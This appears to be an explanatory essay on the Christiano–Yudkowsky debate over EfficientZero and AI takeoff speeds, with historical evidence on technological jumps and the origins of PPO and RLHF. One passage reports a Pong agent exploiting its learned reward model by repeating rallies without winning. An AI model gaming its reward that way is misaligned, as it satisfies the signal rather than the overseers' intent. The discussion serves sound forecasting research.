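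Christiano then pointed out that SPR, rather than MuZero, held the record for small amounts of data in late 2020. SPR came from a much smaller academic group. Progress in the year before EfficientZero was therefore greater than his estimate implied, and EfficientZero's advance was smaller. SPR's published mean was 70% and MuZero's was 56%, which supports his point. Under Gwern's straight-line assumption, the published averages imply that SPR would have needed about 2.8 times as much play to match EfficientZero.

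He still thought EfficientZero was significant progress. By his count, it had improved much faster than the earlier trend on about eight of the games. But he expected that an academic asked beforehand about combining SPR with MuZero's search would have predicted a large gain and said that the obstacle was the work of reimplementing MuZero. He was even less impressed by EfficientZero's results on simple simulated control tasks, because hardly anyone was trying to set records on them.

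He argued that how surprising the result was depended on how fast earlier progress had been and how hard people had been trying. If DeepMind had made a serious effort on this measure and failed, he would have given a new team of similar size perhaps a 10–20% chance of making big progress. An event is not strong evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 10% probability, unless a rival gave it a higher probability and forecast no worse on the many occasions when nothing dramatic happened.

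Christiano's further objection, that the task has "tiny economic relevance", relied on two premises:

1. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump is surprising, and such jumps do not account for most of the total progress.
2. If better performance in a domain is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it.

He offered these as tendencies, not laws. Together they imply that progress will probably be smooth for transformative AI, though not necessarily for Atari, because the enormous value of transformative AI should draw many people to work on it long before anyone builds it.

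Christiano ranked several fields from least to most crowded: EfficientZero's kind of Atari research, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected any field close to producing transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these. He estimated that learning Atari games from small amounts of data was at least a thousand times more neglected than such a field would be. Even language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

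If the premises are right, a jump on Atari is about equally likely whether transformative AI is near or far, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky noticed that the same reasoning applies to many of the smooth benchmark trends that people cited in Christiano's favour, which also came from fields with little commercial value. If Christiano could set EfficientZero aside because nobody would pay for it, he could not count those trends as support. Christiano answered only that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually.

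The premises also depend on what counts as a domain. The Wright brothers had few rivals in heavier-than-air flight, but many more people had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a defender of Christiano could describe the successful approach after any jump as its own uncrowded field, no jump would count against the theory. Christiano avoided this by defining domains by their results. He would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly became the best way to do something people cared about a great deal, even something as broad as making money by any method. Under this definition, a jump could count against the theory, though it leaves open how sudden the jump must be and how much people must care about the result.

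### Why DeepMind worked on Atari at all

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked why DeepMind had built Agent57 and applied MuZero to Atari if Atari was not an interesting benchmark. His question challenges Christiano's second premise. DeepMind was explicitly trying to build general AI and apparently saw learning from limited experience as part of how to get there. If it still neglected this measure, then even well-funded organisations with the right goal might leave important gains for others to find.

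Christiano replied that researchers can use Atari to pose many different problems, and that learning one game extremely quickly was among the less interesting. He considered it more valuable to learn all 57 games with one network. He thought Agent57 mattered mostly because Atari was a historic benchmark that nobody could accuse DeepMind of picking to suit its method. He also noted that DeepMind's only blog posts about Atari in the previous four years were about Agent57 and MuZero. He gave about even odds that DeepMind shared his low opinion of the two-hour task.

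Shah thought DeepMind was too large and varied for that to be true of everyone there. He speculated that the company had not already added next-state prediction to MuZero because it might have hurt performance on board games, and the developers wanted one algorithm for every setting.

Ngo's question also bears on what the two-hour result meant. Some readers took EfficientZero as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. People had often argued that deep learning would not lead to general intelligence without major new ideas, because it needed enormous amounts of experience. EfficientZero started from random network settings and matched a person after the same two hours of practice. Christiano thought the resemblance to human learning was superficial, because most of what the agent has to learn in those two hours is how to interpret the screen, and a person can already see before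 starting to play.

### Cheetahs and neglected research

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required transformative AI to come from mainstream research. Christiano agreed that this was a "load-bearing assumption", and Yudkowsky argued against it.

If the immediate forerunner of transformative AI resembles EfficientZero, whose developers wanted to beat a record rather than sell a product, few people will have worked on it, so by Christiano's own reasoning a large jump would not be surprising. Smooth progress in profitable fields would not be reassuring, because nobody would yet know that this was the field that mattered. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that people would neglect the crucial line of research until transformative AI arrived, since they had neglected promising ideas before.

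His main example was human evolution. As late as 1,000 years ago, cheetahs could move faster than any human. Someone who wanted to invest in speed, and who judged species by how fast they already were, would have improved the cheetah's muscles and tendons, or copied the falcon if they wanted another animal as a model. General intelligence doesn't make a species faster until the species is intelligent enough to build cars and aircraft, and by then it has already transformed the world in other ways.

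Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that companies can copy a successful design from a competitor, while evolution is blind and cannot copy one from another species. He argued that a human investor in evolution's position, able to copy competitors and look for predictable returns, would still have chosen cheetahs. Companies might likewise invest in better factory robots and put little money into the research that leads to general AI, because the early products of that research make poor robots. The investment in robots might fund better chips, but it would not directly improve a system like MuZero.

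Christiano thought the analogy left out the most important customers, the people who design robots or do AI research. Early general AI would not need to be a good factory robot if it could help them. An AI laboratory can use a mediocre automated researcher as soon as it has one, whereas evolution had no way to use early humans to design a faster cheetah. Christiano expected this use to be valuable enough to attract huge investment years before AI could transform the world. He also argued that a method could attract investment without being the best at anything, and that many people would already have been extremely excited if MuZero had come within a factor of four of the best sample efficiency on tasks people care about.

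Yudkowsky replied that if AI could replace the designers of robots, the end would be close or would already have come. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how long AI will be valuable to researchers before it transforms the world. If that interval is several years, investment has time to arrive and Christiano's premises apply, but if it is a few weeks, investment comes too late to make progress smooth. Fast progress on Atari is poor evidence about the interval's length, because an agent that plays Breakout does no research, however well it plays.

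Gwern later objected that people had in fact invested in faster animals, by breeding horses for thousands of years. Some horses now reach about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's top speed, but motor vehicles replaced them anyway. A forecast of transport based on the steady improvement of horses would have been badly wrong. Christiano agreed that new technologies often overtake old ones, but said they usually start out worse, as early cars did, and people can watch them improve before they overtake. His critics answered that a technology attracts little investment while it is worse, which leaves more room for sudden improvement once people switch. The history of the car fits both descriptions, so it is weak evidence for either side.

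### How the exchange ended

On 4 November, Christiano noticed that DeepMind had just published similar work. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) added several kinds of predictive training to MuZero and tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with levels generated by a program. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones.

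Ordinary MuZero averaged 0.50 on the new levels, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Adding SPR's method of predicting future internal states raised this to 0.64. A related method trained the model to distinguish frames that could follow the current one from frames that could not. It reached 0.63 and matched ordinary MuZero's final score with 10 million frames instead of 30 million.

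The benefit almost disappeared when the agents had only 10 levels to practise on. Anand and colleagues warned that researchers who test on a single unchanging task could overlook methods that help in more varied settings. They also tested the agent on a simulated robot arm, with tasks it had not trained on. MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after training on 10 tasks, and 25.0% when the researchers also trained it to reconstruct the image. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 17.7% and 18.5%. Predictive training clearly helped with new layouts of a familiar game, but not with new tasks.

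DeepMind had been working on the same combination. This mattered to the dispute because it meant that the university team had published first but had not left DeepMind far behind. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who had earlier said that next-state prediction seemed an obvious idea, passed on an explanation from a friend at DeepMind. The friend said that the company had tried next-state prediction before it was concerned with learning from little data, found that it did not help when data was plentiful, and then ignored it for a while. This explanation fits the results of Ye and colleagues, whose changes targeted problems that are worst when experience is scarce.

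The next day Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. He had understood Yudkowsky to be claiming an improvement of at least ten times, and thought Yudkowsky should have withdrawn that claim if the true figure was four times and earlier years had brought gains of two and four times. Yudkowsky agreed that he had at first expected a gain of 10 to 100 times, and said that fourfold progress over two years was normal for software and did not count against Christiano's view.

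Karnofsky also asked how large a jump Yudkowsky's forecast required. Yudkowsky said a tenfold gain could be enough, but he was more concerned about an innovation that made an impossible step possible, even if expensive. In his example, a technique that seems to offer a 20% improvement turns out to let a particular system keep learning as it operates, which it could not do before. If he is right, a benchmark could show only a small gain when something important changed. That makes his theory harder to test with benchmarks. It also weakens the original use of EfficientZero, because the size of a gain would no longer be a good guide to its importance.

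On 26 November, Christiano listed what had happened since the argument began. The gain appeared to be much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about the measure. Christiano said he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he deserved some credit when all three were. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and conceded "a Bayes point", meaning that what happened was more probable on Christiano's view than on his own. He blamed his mistake partly on exciting results attracting attention and partly on authors presenting their work as exciting.

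He also explained why one point would not decide the matter. Even if progress comes in jumps, most weeks have no jump, so Christiano should expect to win small amounts of credit most of the time and Yudkowsky to win back a larger amount every year or two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a large jump in any month is 1% on the gradual view and 5% on the jumpy view. Each month without a jump favours the gradual view slightly, by 0.99 to 0.95. After 24 such months, the evidence favours it by about 2.7 to 1. But if one of those months had a jump, the evidence would favour the jumpy view by about 1.9 to 1.

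Christiano accepted that the update was small and belonged in a larger collection of cases, and that the true size of EfficientZero's gain was still unknown. He was also not extremely confident in gradual progress. In a later discussion, he gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double in a single year without first doubling over a four-year period, and perhaps a 10–20% chance of the more abrupt kind of change that Yudkowsky expected.

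The concession established that EfficientZero did not refute Christiano's view, unless the missing measurement would have shown a far larger gain than either man had come to expect. The concession did not test Christiano's premises about money and crowds, because both men ended up treating EfficientZero as an ordinary advance on a neglected measure. It also left open whether the research that leads to transformative AI will be neglected until late, the part of Yudkowsky's argument that did not depend on the size of any gain on Atari.

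Christiano had said he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper became a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots. Otherwise, the two men struggled to find events to which they assigned clearly different probabilities, though they eventually settled on one, AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

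## How money and the number of researchers affect the pace of progress

Christiano expected progress on a measure to be steady when many well-funded people are trying to improve it, and thought jumps were more likely when few are. A simple model shows what conditions this would require, and the history of other technologies gives some evidence on whether it is true.

### A model of two fields

Suppose that researchers in field A try one idea a year, and the idea has an even chance of improving performance fourfold. In field B they try 20 ideas a year, and each has an even chance of giving a twentieth of that gain. Because gains multiply, the twentieth applies to the logarithm:

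ln 4 = 1.386

1.386 / 20 = 0.069

A successful idea in field B therefore improves performance by about 7%. On average, ten of the 20 ideas succeed, and ten gains of 7% compound to double performance. Field A has the same average pace, since performance that quadruples in one year and stays flat in another has doubled twice in two years.

The fields differ in how much one year varies from the next. The standard deviation of a single even-chance gain is half its size, and for independent ideas it grows with the square root of their number:

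field A: 1.386 / 2 = 0.69

field B: √20 × 0.069 / 2 = 0.155

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried each year | 1 | 20 |
| Gain from one success | 4 times | 1.07 times |
| Average pace | 2 times a year | 2 times a year |
| Standard deviation of yearly log gain | 0.69 | 0.155 |
| A usual year | No gain or 4 times | 1.7 to 2.3 times |
| Chance of a fourfold year | 1 in 2 | About 1 in a million |

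Fields A and B advance equally fast over a decade, but progress in field A varies more from year to year. A fourfold gain in a single year is routine in field A but would be astonishing in field B, so seeing one in field A is not a good reason to expect one in field B.

This result depends partly on the assumption that field B's ideas are small. If 19 more people instead joined field A, each with an independent idea as good as the original one, the average yearly gain would be about a millionfold, and the standard deviation would rise from 0.69 to 3.1. Progress would be steadier relative to its new speed, but the swings would be larger. One commenter on the 2021 transcript raised a similar objection, asking why more people should make progress more continuous and not simply faster. Christiano would have to answer that many researchers soon use up the easy large gains, leaving mostly small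 ones. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the supply of ideas that averaging alone can't establish.

Averaging also works less well when ideas succeed or fail together, as they might if every laboratory buys the same chips and copies the same methods. If the correlation between any two of field B's ideas is 0.3, the standard deviation rises from 0.155 to 0.40, and field B typically improves by a factor of 1.3 to 3 in a year.

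Rare large ideas complicate this further. If field B also had a 2% chance each year of a tenfold gain, it would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and during those years it would look exactly like the original field B. Ten years without such a gain are therefore only weak evidence that these ideas don't exist, with a likelihood ratio of 0.82. Yet if they do exist, they account for about four fifths of the variance in yearly progress.

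### Jumps in the history of technology

The main historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused jumps in performance, found records of that performance over time, and measured how many years early each advance arrived. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers counted advances at least ten years ahead as discontinuities, and those at least 100 years ahead as large ones. They also judged whether each earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be convincing.

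The researchers examined 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more and 12 had a large, convincing one. On average, large, convincing jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, or 16% measured in logarithms. These figures are best read as rough upper limits, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In a discussion of algorithms, Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of logarithmic progress on problems people care about, and he found a share above 30% implausible. The historical figures fit that view fairly well, though they don't rule out a jump that matters.

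A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, estimated that between 4 and 12 of 50 technologies had a big jump somewhere in their history. It relied on looser judgments. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and found jumps in only three, though the survey listed nearly all eight as plausible big jumps. Neither estimate is the chance of a jump at the particular stage when AI becomes transformative. A technology might have one jump in two centuries, and that jump could easily come too early or too late to matter.

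The finding closest to the Atari question is that trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.3 for trends in product performance. The researchers defined features as qualities that are desirable but not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. Performance meant how well the product does its job, such as the amount of cotton that one worker can clean in a day. None of the six performance trends had a jump of a century or more.

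Learning an Atari game in two hours resembles a product feature, since few people want that ability for its own sake. The comparison supports Christiano's view, but one weakness is that many of the trends overlap. The four measures of the tallest structures had between five and eight jumps each, so at least 20 of the study's 88 jumps came from closely related records. The results also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. Two measures of British warship size had 17 jumps between them if growth was assumed to be linear or exponential, but none if it was assumed to follow a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Removing those 17 would lower the average number of jumps for product features from 4.6 to about 3.5, which is still far above 0.3.

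A more basic problem is that the study did not count researchers or money. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists as a question for future research whether trends jump less when more effort goes into them. Progress on a feature may be jumpy because people neglect that feature, or because it is physically easy to make it extreme by sacrificing others.

### What caused some of the jumps

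The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, putting it roughly 400 years ahead of the exponential trend. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. Grace could find little reason to build it beyond the enthusiasm of its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrel quickly and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that engineers might have been able to build such a gun earlier but had no reason to accept those drawbacks.

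In cases like these, a jump can happen because someone finally wanted more of a feature, even if technical ability has barely changed. Retuning Rainbow for short Atari runs was a smaller example.

The transatlantic telegraph is harder for Christiano to explain. Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the ocean by ship. The first cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, though it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Fast communication between New York and London was valuable, yet the cable failed within about a month and a working replacement took eight more years, mostly because the project lacked support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts, put in much of his own money and kept finding new investors. Progress jumped on a valuable problem that had not attracted the steady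 crowd of people working on it that Christiano's second premise predicts.

Explosives also jumped in power with the arrival of nuclear weapons, and a lack of money was not the reason. For about a thousand years, the best explosives had been between half and twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The Manhattan Project, which made this jump possible, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. However, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons delivered more explosive force per dollar, a measure closer to value. Christiano regarded the bomb as about the most abrupt case that was plausible for AI, and estimated that a few more years and tens of billions of dollars would have made it a significant improvement in destruction per dollar.

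Some jumps came from steady progress on a different measure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, averaged about four times the liners' record speed. Anyone who had plotted aircraft range could have predicted the jump.

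*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a hypothetical example of this effect, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The AI might produce a minor paper in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15 and transform society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the rate of improvement is the same. So even if large numbers of researchers make AI capabilities improve smoothly, the economic effects may not be smooth.

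### Chess and Go

Neither chess nor Go programs earn much money directly, but their histories look different. Chess was a favourite example of people who expect gradual progress, and Yudkowsky used Go as an example of a jump.

A chess program's strength is usually measured by its Elo rating, which it raises by beating highly rated opponents. A player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best programs tested by a Swedish computer chess association between 1984 and 2018. It found no advance that was ten or more years ahead of the trend. One advance in 2008 was four years ahead, which stood out because progress was otherwise regular.

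DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015, a result some experts had expected to take another decade. Christiano argued in 2021 that Go had more room for a sudden gain because it had attracted extremely little investment. He also thought the first AlphaGo was less of a jump than people remembered. He estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is a unit of playing strength based on the handicap system. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, but about one stone of that came from using more computation during play, so its strength was close to the trend.

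AlphaGo's successor in 2017 was further ahead. Christiano put it about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs, with a previous rate of about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend

Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and allowed for ratings from self-play, which tend to exaggerate differences. He first thought the Go program was five or six years ahead of the trend, but after some corrections settled on about ten, which would put Go on the edge of what AI Impacts counts as a jump. Yudkowsky worried that people could choose the unit afterwards to make progress look regular, and thought that going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap by any ordinary standard. Christiano replied that his trend line dated from 2014.

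Just before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* examined how much of the gain came from additional resources. Between 15 and 20 people had built AlphaGo, while one or two worked on Facebook's competing program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which are much faster at running neural networks. Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's used up to 64 graphics processors.

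In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 depending on the number of processors, which is roughly the gap between an amateur and a professional. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was only slightly better than the leading commercial programs. Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks, and Facebook's had risen by two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

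Brundage concluded that forecasters should adjust a result for hardware, data and effort before using it to measure progress in algorithms. He cited Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation, which predicted superhuman Go in four years and was off by about a year. It was unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a properly adjusted trend, partly because nobody was modelling such trends carefully.

Go supports part of Christiano's view, since the game was neglected and performance rose quickly once a company suddenly put far more resources into it. But crowdedness is of limited use as a forecast, because a field can stop being neglected in a few months if a large laboratory moves 20 experts and a large computing cluster onto it. Someone counting Go researchers in early 2014 would have learned little about how much effort DeepMind was about to put in.

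### How often records fall by a large amount

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) looked at every improvement in long lists of records, whereas case studies tend to collect dramatic events. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible, and their community keeps careful records. The speedrunning data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories. The machine-learning data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021.

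In both datasets, improvements usually got smaller as records accumulated. Erdil and Sevilla modelled a typical improvement as

size of improvement ∝ (number of records so far)^β

They estimated β at about −0.93 for speedruns and −0.57 for machine learning. At those values, the tenth improvement is typically about 12% as large as the first for a speedrun and about 27% as large for a machine-learning benchmark. They measured improvement in the logarithm of the time for speedruns and in the logarithm of the odds of an error for the benchmarks.

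Individual improvements varied widely around this average. The top of the model's 95% range for the next improvement is about 55 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla estimated that about one in 50 improvements is ten times as large as recent ones. On a benchmark with a 20% error rate, a typical improvement of 0.135 in log odds, the size their model predicts after about 55 records, would lower the error rate to about 18%. An improvement of 1 in log odds, which has a chance of about 2% under the model, would lower it to about 8%.

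If one in 50 of the 1,552 machine-learning improvements were this large, there would be around 31 large ones. Someone following the whole field would see them regularly, and would probably hear about them more than about the other 1,500, but might never see one by following a single benchmark.

The shrinking gains fit the idea that people use up large improvements first, but the study did not measure effort. The number of past records is at best a rough substitute for the number of people who have worked on a problem. The benchmark data included only measures that run from 0% to 100%, such as error rates, so it did not cover Atari scores, which have no such limit.

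Erdil and Sevilla found evidence against a simple model in which people make independent attempts at a constant rate and each attempt is a random draw from the same fixed range of results. Under that model, records would soon become rare. A record that 10% of attempts would beat lasts about ten attempts on average, one that 5% would beat lasts about 20, and the wait between records would eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Actual waits grew slowly or not at all. Either the number of attempts was rising very fast, or later attempts were better because people learned from earlier ones. In the second case, doubling the number of researchers does more than double the number of attempts, because each discovery can improve everyone's next attempt.

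Some speedruns also switched abruptly from slow to faster progress. The data contained too few of these switches for the model to predict them, though they may matter most to someone forecasting AI.

### Objections to the crowdedness argument

Christiano had answered the worry about where a field begins and ends by defining fields by their results, but commenters on the 2021 transcript pressed him further. Progress in a broad field is smoother than in a narrow one because the ups and downs of its parts average out, so the same advance can look sudden or gradual depending on how broad a measure someone chooses. The Manhattan Project might look like a small step in military technology if the average weights every subfield equally, but it looks enormous if subfields are weighted by their effect on the world. One commenter argued that the effects of inventions are so unequal that the correct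 average would still have large jumps.

Defining a field by what customers want, such as cheap translation or fast travel, removes some of this freedom, but it leaves open how to combine speed, cost, range and reliability. Transatlantic flight was a jump in speed, but the first flight carried two men in a converted bomber and would have been useless to most ocean liner passengers.

Another commenter suggested that Christiano had cause and effect backwards. Many people can make a living in a field that offers many small, valuable improvements, but most researchers will go elsewhere if a field offers only a few large improvements that take exceptional people to find. Progress in crowded fields would then be smooth even if the number of researchers had no effect on the size of gains. On this account, the number of people now working on AI is evidence about the kind of progress available today,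 but only weak evidence about the next important idea.

The two explanations predict different outcomes when people enter a field for reasons unrelated to how easy it is to improve, such as a war, a prize or a company's ambition. If having more researchers makes progress smoother, jumps should become smaller after the newcomers have settled in, but if smooth progress attracts researchers, progress should stay as uneven as it was before. Go and nuclear weapons show that a sudden increase in funding can itself produce a jump, so a fair test would have to exclude the first few years. None of the historical studies contains the data on effort needed for this test.

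Another objection is that a new approach may change the speed of progress without causing a jump when it appears. Suppose an established technology doubles in performance every year. A new one starts with a sixteenth of the performance but quadruples every year. The new technology catches up after four years, with no jump in the best available performance. Five years after that, performance is 32 times what the old trend predicted.

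Christiano replied, much as he had to Gwern about horses and cars, that in important fields people notice and invest well before the two lines cross, so forecasters get several years of warning. Another participant doubted that new ideas usually change the pace of progress, since many only keep an existing trend going. For example, computations per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after engineers invented the modern transistor design in 1959.

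Grace found more support for changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, and a jump also makes a change in rate easier to notice. If the pattern is real, forecasters shouldn't dismiss a jump as a one-off, because faster progress may follow.

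Atari 100k has not followed that pattern. If EfficientZero was a jump, it came near the end of the fast period, and scores rose more slowly afterwards.

### Why people work on problems that pay little

Christiano's second premise is that valuable problems usually attract many people. But people crowd into unprofitable activities for many other reasons, so a problem that attracts many people isn't necessarily valuable. Speedrunners have set thousands of records with little prospect of being paid. People long regarded chess as a sign of general intelligence, which gave researchers a scientific reason to work on it and journalists a reason to write about it. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, a title for the fastest passenger liner on the Atlantic, and the *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for the first non-stop flight across it.

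Atari games attract researchers regardless of their commercial value because they take little compute to simulate, have shared scoring, and let researchers report a higher score as a clear result in a paper. This also leads researchers to work more on some problems than others. A laboratory that wants the highest possible score may spend years on Atari without trying to build a system that can learn a game from two hours of play.

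A valuable task can lack all these attractions. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky used machine translation as a possible example. He imagined perhaps 300 programmers worldwide, most of them making small changes that beat the previous record by about 1% and led to a publication. He thought removing language barriers would be worth a great deal to the world, but the field did not excite Silicon Valley. Christiano doubted that an outsider would suddenly overtake Google at Google's prices. But he found it quite plausible that ten competent people could build something significantly better than Google Translate, and said he would need to learn more about the economics before deciding how surprising that would be.

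Researchers and investors respond to the revenue they can capture, which may be much smaller than the value to users. Christiano guessed that high-quality machine translation might bring in only tens of millions of dollars a year in 2024, since Google would still give most of it away. A service can therefore be worth billions to its users and still support only a small research effort. Telegraph investors faced a related problem, because they could not be sure that a cable would survive long enough to earn anything. "Economic value" is too broad a term for Christiano's premise, because the number of people working on a problem depends more on the profit they expect to make, along with prestige and ease of measurement.

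### What a jump on a neglected measure tells a forecaster

A forecaster who sees a jump in performance in a low-value domain should first check whether effort rose at the same time. Even if it did, the result is still informative. Brundage thought AlphaGo showed that deep reinforcement learning could make good use of much more hardware and data, and that a concentrated effort could succeed on a problem considered difficult. This is a reason to expect fast gains on other neglected problems, including valuable ones, if a well-funded laboratory decides to work on them and can measure success as easily as in Go.

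The jump is much weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. In field A, the chance of a fourfold jump in a given year is 50%, regardless of what is happening in the rest of the economy. Even if that chance rose to 55% when transformative AI was near, because more talented people would be working on all kinds of AI, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1.

A similar jump in a crowded field would be more informative about how progress works. A forecaster might be 95% sure that a field is like the original field B and give a 5% chance to the version with a rare tenfold idea. A single year with at least a fourfold gain would raise that 5% to about 99.9%, because the original field B almost never produces such a year. The same gain in field A would not change the forecaster's opinion of field B.

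## Whether methods developed on games reach economically valuable systems

Progress on Atari could still bring transformative AI nearer if the methods behind it are useful elsewhere, and some have been. Companies train language models with methods derived from two that researchers tested on Atari in 2017. DeepMind has used its board-game techniques to compress video and speed up sorting, but EfficientZero has had no comparable success.

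### Two methods from 2017

An agent's policy gives each possible action a probability. One way to train it is to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the others. Researchers would like to learn from each batch of play several times, but this can change the policy so much that performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simple remedy, known as PPO. It tracks how far the policy has moved since the agent collected the data:

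ratio = new probability of the action / old probability of the action

Training gains nothing from pushing this ratio beyond set limits, such as 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a 10% probability, training can benefit from raising it to 12%, but not from raising it further until the agent has played again.

Schulman and colleagues chose this rule by testing alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks that needed little computation. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without the limits. They then compared PPO with two other algorithms, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won on 30 games when they averaged scores over all of training. When they counted only the last 100 rounds of play, ACER won on 28 and PPO on 19. Anyone choosing an algorithm by its final Atari scores would therefore have picked ACER. PPO's advantage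 was its simplicity, since it required changing only a few lines of a basic program.

In the same year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tackled tasks that have no score. The lead author was the same Paul Christiano who later argued with Yudkowsky about EfficientZero. Their system showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to assign rewards that would explain the answers. If it gave clips A and B total rewards of R_A and R_B, its predicted chance that the person would prefer A was

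e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, much as chess ratings convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to earn the predicted rewards.

Christiano and colleagues hid the scores of seven Atari games from their agents and trained them on 5,500 human comparisons per game, which took about five hours of human work. The agents learned a lot on most of the games, but often did less well than agents trained on the score. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to clear the first level. The method could also teach behaviour that no score described. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

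### What language models required

One can treat a language model as an agent whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next word or part of a word. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined PPO with a reward model in this way. It started from a model that could already write, and added a penalty for moving away from that model:

training reward = predicted human preference − β × (departure from the original model)

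β sets the strength of the penalty. Some penalty is necessary because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and training can exploit its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had seen this in Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. They noted that researchers had originally developed learning from human feedback for simulated robots and Atari games. Forty contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked answers from the resulting models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO to train the language model against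 it. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with less than 1% as many parameters as GPT-3.

Some of this improvement came from imitating the written examples. But when the contractors compared InstructGPT with a model that had only imitated the examples, they preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, so the later stages, which used the methods from 2017, made a substantial difference. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of language still came from its pretraining on text. PPO also made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed more of the original pretraining into this stage.

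Language models have since learned to reason with a variant of PPO. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used one called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and for problems in mathematics a program checks whether they are right. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. PPO normally needs another neural network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, without any human comparisons. DeepSeek kept PPO's limit on the ratio, but in one stage of training a later model, it loosened the limit enough to let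 a probability rise elevenfold.

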